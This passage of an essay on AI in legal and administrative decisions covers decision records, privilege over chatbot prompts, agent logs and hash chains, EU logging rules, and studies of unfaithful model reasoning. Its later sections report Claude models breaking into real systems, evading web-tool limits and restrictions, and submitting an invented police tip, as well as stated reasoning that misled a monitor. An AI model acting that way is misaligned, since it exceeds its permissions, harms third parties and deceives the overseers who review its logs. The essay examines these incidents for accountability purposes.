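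Citation checks need to cover the cited passage as well as the case name. A box marked "citation verified" would not have caught the invented paragraphs that the Mumbai insolvency order attributed to real cases.

The sources need more care if AI produced them. The Transparency Project's *How far can CoPilot be used in writing social work assessments* (2026) describes research on English social workers who record meetings with an AI note-taking tool. The original audio is not available later, and the tool tends to fill gaps. If the benefits officer relied on such notes of an interview, the agency should keep the recording or ask the applicant to confirm the notes within a few days.

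The same article shows why a signed declaration cannot replace the rest of the record. In Cornwall County Council v M, a family case heard in September 2026, an independent social worker said that she had made limited use of Microsoft's Copilot, had not used it for her professional analysis, and had reviewed her reports and took full responsibility for them. Her later reports contained remarks that the chatbot had evidently addressed to her, including that a version was "more likely to withstand cross-examination". The judge saw no significant problem with using Copilot for transcription, grammar and spelling, but the stray remarks suggested that it had done more than that and that the social worker had not read the result closely.

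Not every use needs all eight entries. If the officer had written the whole letter and used AI only to correct its spelling, the uncorrected text and a line naming the tool and the task would be enough. The full record is for cases in which the model's output bears on the facts, the rule or the result. Software can capture most of it automatically. Only the officer's note and the citation checks take real effort, and an officer should be doing the thinking behind both anyway.

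The agency must also be able to show that it did not write the record afterwards. An officer facing a complaint could easily backdate a note, and Judge Wingate's corrected order in Mississippi carried the date of the order it replaced. The system, not the officer, should timestamp each entry and reveal later changes, for instance through the hash chains some developers use for AI agent logs.

### What the record would do in a challenge

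If the applicant claims that a chatbot decided her case, the agency can produce the 10:05 note and the prompt that followed it. If she complains that she could not see what the model relied on, the agency can give her the three sources. A French claimant who asked would already be entitled to much of this information.

The record would also help her if the agency were wrong. Suppose another 1,500 pounds in her account was injury compensation under a different label. Her savings would then come to 15,900 pounds, and she would qualify. From the officer's line about the 2,000 pounds, she could see that nobody had considered the other payment. She could then bring an ordinary appeal on the facts, unrelated to AI. She might never have found the error if the agency had written only that her savings were too high.

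A careless officer's record, by contrast, might contain the prompt "Write a refusal for this claim", a draft with an invented ruling, and a signature added 40 seconds later without any edits. This record would give a court good evidence of improper delegation, but only if the agency kept it.

This tempts agencies to keep no records, as Axon's product manager acknowledged when he spoke of disclosure headaches. A duty to keep records therefore needs a consequence for breaking it. Annulling every decision with a missing log would be excessive, for the reasons that make France's automatic nullity hard to extend. A better approach would be that when an agency cannot produce a required record, the court may assume the record would have supported the applicant, unless other evidence shows the decision was sound. In the example, the bank statements and the rule the agency applied might be enough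 to uphold the refusal even if the agency had lost everything else.

Records can also be used to overturn a decision that deserves to stand. The officer caught the invented tribunal ruling, but the stored draft would prove that the ruling had been part of the process. Read literally, the Indian Supreme Court's "iota" rule would void the refusal for that reason alone. Until a court rejects that reading, an Indian official who keeps a full record takes a risk that deleting the draft would avoid. A legislature could address this by building on California's provision that an AI draft is not the officer's statement, and provide that a rejected draft is evidence of how the official worked but never a defect in the decision.

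### Secrecy of deliberations and access to prompts

The difficulty is greater for judges and arbitrators than for a benefits officer, whose working notes may be embarrassing to disclose. Many legal systems protect judges' deliberations as a matter of principle, so that judges can test an idea and abandon it without having to defend it. Prompts can reveal as much of that thinking as a conversation with a colleague. For example, a judge might ask a chatbot for the best argument that a witness lied, then decide to believe the witness. If the losing side could read the prompt, it could base an appeal on an idea the judge had rejected.

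Secrecy can also protect a judge who did not deliberate. Chubut's highest court relied on that secrecy when it told appeal judges not to look behind Richeri's published reasons. Its position would be easier to accept if someone independent could do so.

Dividing the record into two parts from the start would make it easier to separate a judge's conduct from their reasoning, a distinction that a court might have drawn in LaPaglia's case. The parties could see which tool was used and when, along with the sources and citation checks. Prompts, drafts and notes would stay sealed unless the challenger showed a solid reason for doubt. A different judge would then read them in private and report only whether the decision-maker had exercised their own judgment.

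Courts already read disputed documents in private. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a civil case in Michigan, Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti privately read two internal investigation reports before deciding that a company could withhold them.

Sealing records does little to protect confidentiality if the prompts are on a commercial company's servers, which was Justice Sheehan's worry in Quebec. India's draft bans any use of AI that may compromise the confidentiality of deliberations, and a judge who uses a consumer chatbot plausibly does that whether or not the court keeps a copy of the prompts. Courts that want records of AI use as well as confidential deliberations will need AI tools they control.

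### When opponents demand the chat records

On 10 February 2026 two American judges reached opposite results on whether someone's exchanges with a chatbot could stay private. Both disputes concerned people preparing for litigation, not officials who had to justify a decision, but they show that such exchanges might not stay private once a lawsuit starts.

*United States v. Heppner* (Rakoff, 2026) concerned Bradley Heppner, an executive accused of defrauding investors of more than 150 million dollars. After learning he was a target of the investigation, he used Anthropic's chatbot Claude to write reports outlining a possible defence. FBI agents seized from his home about 31 documents recording these exchanges, and his lawyers tried to keep them from the prosecutors.

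Judge Jed Rakoff ruled for the prosecutors and published his reasons a week later. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications with a lawyer, and Claude is not a lawyer. Heppner's exchanges with Claude were also not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy let the company collect and disclose them to others, including government regulators. The work-product rule, which protects material prepared for litigation, did not apply because Heppner had acted on his own initiative and the documents did not reflect his lawyers' strategy. Rakoff accepted that the answer might have been different if Heppner's lawyers had told him to use Claude.

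In *Warner v. Gilbarco* (2026), in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, the companies Sohyon Warner had sued demanded all information about her use of AI tools in the lawsuit. Judge Patti refused the demand because it came after the deadline and was at best marginally relevant. He found that the work-product rule would have protected the material anyway, since the rule also covers people who represent themselves, as Warner did. She had not forfeited that protection by using ChatGPT, he found, because such programs "are tools, not persons".

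The rulings conflict less than they seem to. Sharing a document with almost any outsider can end attorney-client privilege, but work-product protection normally ends only if the document goes to an opponent or somewhere an opponent is likely to get it. Warner was also representing herself, while Heppner had lawyers but worked without their direction. The real disagreement is over whether the work-product rule protects a litigant's own thinking or only a lawyer's.

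Later rulings have mostly favoured protecting AI prompts and outputs from discovery. Spencer Fane's *Courts Begin Shielding AI Prompts and Outputs From Discovery* (2026) describes decisions from New York and Texas that protected AI-assisted work on a lawsuit. Two federal rulings in California treat lawyers' own prompts as work product, according to Inside Class Actions' *A Closer Look The Discoverability of Artificial Intelligence Prompts* (2026).

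None of these protections would cover a benefits office's decision record. The work-product rule covers material prepared because of litigation, and the officer prompted the model in the ordinary course of business, before anyone had complained. If the agency's lawyers later used AI to plan their defence, the rule would probably protect those prompts.

The office might instead claim the American privilege for government deliberations, but that privilege protects opinions better than facts. Patti noted in Warner that the other side may be able to obtain factual summaries in government documents because they are not deliberative. By that reasoning, the office would probably have to hand over the model's summary of the bank statements, but might not have to hand over the officer's note weighing the claim.

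An agency should therefore assume that an opponent will read most of what its officials type into a chatbot, and design its records accordingly. Short factual entries are easier to disclose than a long conversation in which an official speculates about an applicant's honesty. The record also holds the applicant's own financial or medical details, so the agency should restrict who can open it and delete it when the time for any challenge has passed. Keeping less than that would do little to protect the agency, because the company that runs the chatbot may hold a copy, and prosecutors obtained Heppner's exchanges even though no one had set out to keep a record for them.

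## Logs of AI agents as evidence

An AI agent carries out tasks in several steps using software tools. It could open an application, read the bank statements, look up the rule, write a refusal letter and send it without anyone watching each step, whereas an officer who asks a chatbot to write the letter still does the rest of the job. If the applicant later complained that the agency had ignored an injury payment, the main evidence would be the agent's log, which automatically records its inputs, outputs and actions.

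### What a log contains

An agent consists of a language model and a program around it, which developers call the harness. The harness sends the model its instructions, carries out the actions the model requests, passes back the results and writes the log. A complete log contains the instructions, the exact model version, every tool call with its details (such as the address and text of an email), every result, any approval a person gave, and the reasoning the model wrote.

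*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives a sample log entry for an imaginary firm whose agent emails documents. The entry records the agent's version, the person the agent was working for, the tool, the recipient, the attachment, the approval and the time to the second. In a dispute, the details of the tool call matter most, because an entry containing only "sent email" would not show which document went to whom.

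Developers usually keep logs to find faults in their software, and a log that is good enough for that purpose may be poor evidence. They may delete entries after a few weeks, shorten long results, or record the model under a general name that the provider later gives to a newer version. As a result, an applicant's lawyer who asks a year later which bank statement the model read may get no answer.

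A log can also omit things without any sign of a gap. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in SWE-agent, a widely used harness for coding agents that accepts one tool call at a time. When the model sent several calls in one reply, the harness rejected the reply and asked for a single call, but it saved neither the reply nor the rejection. In 19 of 28 runs with one company's model, the log lacked calls that the model had made. In a benefits case, the lost reply might have contained a request to look up the injury payment, and it would seem from the log that the model never made one.

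The researchers compared 365 records of AI agent runs with an independent account of the same runs and found 33 that would mislead a reader, nearly all from SWE-agent. Nothing in a record shows whether it is misleading. The researchers also had a language model examine the source code of 16 agent frameworks. None kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

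### The EU's logging rules

Three articles of the EU's 2024 AI Act deal with logs, and they apply only to AI systems the Act classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires such a system to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events", so that people can identify risks and monitor how it works. Article 19 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to keep the logs it controls. Article 26(6) puts the same duty on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. As adopted, the Act requires both to keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other EU or national law provides otherwise.

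Annex III of the Act lists the main high-risk uses, which include helping judges research and interpret facts and law, similar work in alternative dispute resolution, and assessing whether people qualify for public benefits. The rules would therefore cover many of the decisions that people have challenged over AI. They would do little about a judge who uses an ordinary chatbot on a private account, because high-risk status depends mainly on the purpose the provider intended and a court can keep only the logs it controls.

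None of the three duties applies yet. They were due to start for Annex III systems on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as 2 December 2027. For AI in products that Annex I covers, Zhao gives 2 August 2028.

A six-month minimum is too short for many legal challenges. In the humanities case, the judge ordered the US government to hand over its internal data more than eight months after the grants ended. Under a six-month minimum, an agency could by then have lawfully deleted the ChatGPT exchanges. The requirement that the retention period suit the system's purpose may help, because a court could reasonably hold that logs of a decision open to appeal must be kept until the appeal ends. California's rule for police reports is safer because it requires the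 AI draft to be kept as long as the report.

The Act is also vague about what logs must contain. Article 12 lists specific fields only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits. These systems must record when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result. For other systems, Zhao points out, Article 12 does not specify which records would prove a particular claim. A breach can lead to a fine, but missing logs do not make a decision void under the Act.

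### How a hash chain works

Developers who want a tamper-evident log usually use a hash chain. A hash function is a formula that turns any text into a short string of fixed length, called a digest. The same text always produces the same digest, but changing one comma produces a completely different one. Designers also aim to make it infeasible to find a second text with the same digest.

In a hash chain, the software calculates each entry's digest from that entry's content and the previous entry's digest. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which proposes an authorisation system for agents, also numbers the entries and includes each number in the calculation, so a missing number reveals a deletion in the middle of the log.

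Suppose an agent handles a rent claim like the earlier one, where the savings limit was 16,000 pounds. It reads that the applicant has 15,900 pounds but refuses her claim anyway. The table shows the log, with short, made-up digests instead of the 64-character ones that SHA-256, a common hash function, would produce.

| Entry | What it records | Digest of the entry before | Own digest | Own digest after a full rewrite |
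|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Officer asks the agent to process the claim | None | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2 | Agent reads savings of 15,900 pounds | 7c1e | b40a | 91d6 |
| 3 | Officer's account approves a refusal | b40a | e29d | c77f |
| 4 | Agent sends the refusal letter | e29d | 5f83 | 08ba |

When the applicant complains, someone at the agency changes 15,900 to 17,900 in entry 2. That entry's digest is now 91d6, but entry 3 still contains b40a, so the check fails between entries 2 and 3. If that person replaces b40a in entry 3, the digest of entry 3 changes to c77f and no longer matches the one recorded in entry 4.

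The culprit can avoid this by recalculating every digest from entry 2 onwards, which takes a computer a fraction of a second. The new file has no breaks, so nobody who sees only that file can tell it was rewritten. But its latest digest is now 08ba. If the applicant's lawyer received 5f83 on the day of the refusal, the mismatch proves that someone changed the log. The lawyer's digest would also reveal if someone had simply deleted entry 4, even though the remaining three entries still match each other.

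This protection fails if the agency alone holds the latest digest, because it can replace that too. *aiAuthZ* lets operators copy the digest to outside storage that accepts additions but no changes. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes recording digests on a blockchain, but says a timestamping service or a public log could do the same job. It warns that a log within the operator's control does not "remove the operator from the trust model". The outside holder learns nothing useful about the applicant, because a digest does not reveal the text behind it. An agency could also print entry 3's digest on the refusal letter at no cost, so that the applicant could check the first three entries.

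The agency must hand over the digest promptly. A digest sent a month later proves only that nobody has changed the log since the digest was sent. If Judge Wingate's court in Mississippi had sent out a digest of his original order when it docketed the order, nobody could have doubted that the second order, which bore the same date, was a replacement.

The technique is well tested. *NovaFabric* (2026), which applies it to agents, traces it to Haber and Stornetta's 1991 paper on timestamping digital documents. A similar method now supports Certificate Transparency, the public logs of the certificates websites use to prove their identity.

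*aiAuthZ* reconciles a permanent chain with the duty to delete personal data by calculating each entry's digest from a digest of the content. The software can therefore erase an applicant's bank details and the chain still passes the check. The log then shows that a decision took place and what it was, but no longer contains the evidence behind it.

### What the chain cannot show

A hash chain protects a log entry only after the harness has written it. Dai and colleagues gave a hash chain to aider, another coding harness, and then made aider write false records. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

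A log written by the operator's own software cannot show whether the agent also did something the log omits. Zhao's proof compares two possible histories. In one, the agent did exactly what the log records. In the other, it also sent one forbidden email and logged nothing about it. Both histories produce the same log, so no reading of it can establish which one happened. A stronger seal, such as a signature or an outside digest, would not help, because the missing email alters neither.

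Careful reading does not reliably reveal whether a log has been altered. Dai and colleagues altered 115 records in one place each and asked AI and human readers to judge whether a record had been tampered with. One AI model caught 49% of the altered records and wrongly suspected 5% of the genuine ones. Another caught 85% but wrongly suspected 42%. Human readers, voting in groups of three, caught 37% and wrongly suspected 10%. The researchers chose changes that were hard to spot, so these figures are a poor guide to how often readers would catch crude forgeries. But a judge with only the agency's log would have no obvious advantage over these readers.

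The remedy in *Hearsay* is a second record that the harness cannot write to. It covers everything that passed between the harness and the model, every program the harness started and every file it changed. *Hearsay* compares this record with the harness's own. Anything only in the outside record is an omission, and anything only in the harness's record is an invention or a change. Using rules fixed before the runs, this method found 64 of 66 alterations and wrongly flagged none of 84 genuine records.

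In an earlier test, the method wrongly flagged 37 of 115 genuine records until the researchers widened its list of harmless differences. All the tests used coding tasks of up to seven minutes, so they don't show how well the method works for an agent that spends a day on emails and web pages.

A second record helps less if the operator controls that one as well. The company that provides the model may hold its own copy, and when the researchers retrieved the provider's copies of 708 model calls, every one matched. Neither copy would reveal that someone had falsified a document before the model read it. The researchers tested this by changing failed software test results to passes before the model saw them. The record of the model's traffic contained the false results, but the record of the programs revealed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide. If someone altered an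 applicant's bank statement before the agent read it, the equivalent check would be to compare it with the bank's own copy.

US federal courts accept matching digests as proof that a copy is identical to the original. They also usually admit routine business records as evidence of the events recorded, unless the opponent shows that the business made them in an untrustworthy way. Lawyers who oppose an agent's log could now cite the SWE-agent gaps to argue this, at least if the same software wrote the log.

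In Zhao's example, the firm states that "a person approves every external email". For one email, an authorisation server separate from the agent recorded that a user had approved the recipient and the attachment. Four seconds later the mail gateway, also separate, recorded the delivery of a file with the same digest. Three records written by three different sources agree, so the firm can prove its claim for that email. For another email, only the agent's own chat window recorded a confirmation. The authorisation server held no approval, so the email broke the firm's policy regardless of what the user had clicked.

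In a third case, the server's log for the relevant hour was lost during a storage migration. Zhao calls the question undecidable, which is the right answer for an auditor, but a court has to rule for one side. A presumption against whoever lost a required record would let it do so.

Even for the first email, the records prove only that someone using that account approved it. The time taken cannot prove that the person read the attachment, just as it cannot for an officer who signs a letter. Zhao also suggests letting people approve a defined batch of actions at once, because constant requests encourage them to click without looking. That may suit routine emails, but it would work badly for legal decisions. An officer who approves fifty refusals together has probably not considered any of them, and French law, for example, expects human involvement to be more than a formality.

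Zhao's proof implies that a single proven violation refutes a claim that an AI agent always followed a policy, but confirming the claim requires independent records of every action. This favours challengers, because an applicant can use even a poor log against the agency that kept it, while the agency needs better records to defend itself.

### Whether stated reasons explain an answer

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and logs often keep this text. A court may be inclined to treat it as the true explanation of the model's action because it resembles an official's private notes. Researchers test whether the explanation is true by changing something in the input and checking whether the answer and the stated reasons change with it.

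The most recent evidence is Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), which examines four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking exercises. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake made this false. The models may have attacked only because they believed they were in a simulation, so researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the target was real. Anthropic writes that Claude Mythos 5 still attacked "despite acknowledging a greater possibility of real-world harm", so a belief that nothing was real cannot fully explain its behavior.

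The stated reasoning also affected the reviewers. According to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, an automated monitor flagged 1% of the actions as problems when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when the researchers removed it. These tasks are unusual, and the gap may be smaller for office work, but reviewers of an agent's log should still read the actions before the explanations.

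In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured the effect more directly in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, evidently because of the hint, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%.

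Another study that year, *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, found far lower rates of misleading reasoning. Iván Arcuschin and colleagues asked models pairs of opposite questions without hints, such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X. A model that answers yes to both, with a plausible argument each time, has probably made up at least one of the arguments to fit its answer. This happened in 13% of cases with GPT-4o mini but only 0.04% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its reasoning mode.

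The two results for Claude are compatible because Chen's team looked only at cases in which something had pushed the model towards an answer, while Arcuschin's team counted ordinary questions, where usually nothing had. The reasons a model gives are therefore least reliable when the input pushes it towards an answer, as an officer's instruction to "write a refusal" does.

The first well-known experiment, by Miles Turpin and colleagues in 2023, used models that are now obsolete. The researchers arranged the examples in a prompt so that the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Only one of the 426 explanations that supported a biased answer mentioned the pattern.

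The reasons a model gives are therefore better evidence that a factor influenced its output than that a factor did not. ChatGPT's mentions of race and religion helped the humanities grantees' case, but if it had mentioned neither, that would have been very weak evidence that they had no influence.

A model usually writes its reasoning before its answer, unlike an official who invents reasons afterwards, but that reasoning can still misstate what drove the answer. A model's decision can be tested in a way that an official's can't, because anyone with the same model and inputs can repeat it. A court expert could run the rent claim 100 times as it was and 100 times with a different surname, then compare how often the model refused it.

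A rerun test requires the exact model version and the instructions and documents the model received. If an agency can keep only part of its log, it should prioritize these over the reasoning text. It should also ask how long the provider will keep the old model available, since even the best log is of little use for a rerun without that model.

### Why a false police tip went unnoticed

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of unwanted behaviour by Claude models on real websites and servers. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, got round restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact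 minimal.

The best-documented case began on 18 July. Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One page, about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, had a form for sending tips to the police. Claude wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Philadelphia police learned of this on 7 October, 81 days later, when Anthropic told them.

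The log preserved the text Claude submitted, so investigators could compare it with the page and see that the page contained no description of anyone. They also had Claude's instructions. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that these barred Claude from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things or submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". Investigators could therefore find the gap in the instructions without relying on Claude's own account of its motives.

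The police also had an independent record of the tip. Once they knew what to look for, they found it in the website's files, where it had been marked as spam and never forwarded. That record confirmed that the tip had been submitted, and Anthropic's log showed where it came from. For 81 days, each organisation held one of the two records and had no reason to look for the other.

The order in which Anthropic searched its logs probably explains most of the delay. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) describes a review that started in July with cybersecurity tests, where internet access should have been off. The review then moved to other tests with internet access, looking first for incidents as serious as the earlier break-ins and then for milder ones. A short message in an ordinary test would have come late in that sequence. Automatic alarms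 might also have missed it, since Claude had broken no explicit rule about forms.

Anthropic's first search for serious incidents, which had covered about 141,000 transcripts by July, found three break-ins but missed a fourth. Staff discovered it in August, in a set of transcripts the scan had overlooked, while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. An automated pass flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those. No human team could read that many, but a model reviewing another model's log may accept unsound justifications in it, as the monitor did in the September study.

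The police called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic has switched off live internet access in its internal tests until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Rijo notes that the report does not give the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed or the share of runs affected, so outsiders still cannot tell how common the behaviour was.

A public agency needs to read its AI agents' logs as well as keep them. If the tip had reached a detective and helped to justify a search warrant, the suspect's lawyer would have had no reason to ask whether a machine had written it, and the log proving that one had would have been on a company's servers in another state. An agency that lets AI agents act outside its own systems should check samples of their logs within days, and tell the people they contact that they are hearing from an AI agent.

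### What draft standards ask for

Standards bodies are now writing the logging details that the AI Act leaves out. An international standard on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, reached its final-draft stage in August 2026, and a European one, prEN 18229-1, is awaiting approval. The European standard could matter more in court because, under the Act, a system that follows an officially listed European standard is presumed to comply with the legal duties that standard covers.

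For agents, the most relevant text is a September 2026 draft from the IETF, the body that writes the internet's technical standards. Zhao reports that it requires audit records to be tamper-evident and lists seven minimum fields. Under the draft, confirmations clicked in the agent's own window "do not by themselves constitute authorization". The draft is a work in progress and is not binding.

The IETF's minimum fields for AI agent logs include the action the agent requested but not the details that determine its effect, such as the recipient of an email. OWASP, a software security organisation, advises developers to log those details. In the Philadelphia case, a log with only the IETF's minimum fields would have recorded that Claude submitted a form, but not the invented sighting that made the submission false.

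Zhao mainly proposes that every organisation name a second source of records, such as a mail gateway, for each type of consequential action, and routinely compare those records with the agent's. This would be expensive for an office that uses agents for everything, but much more reasonable for the few actions that change someone's legal position, such as sending a refusal, imposing a fine or filing a document in court. The recipient of such an action already has a record that the agent did not write.
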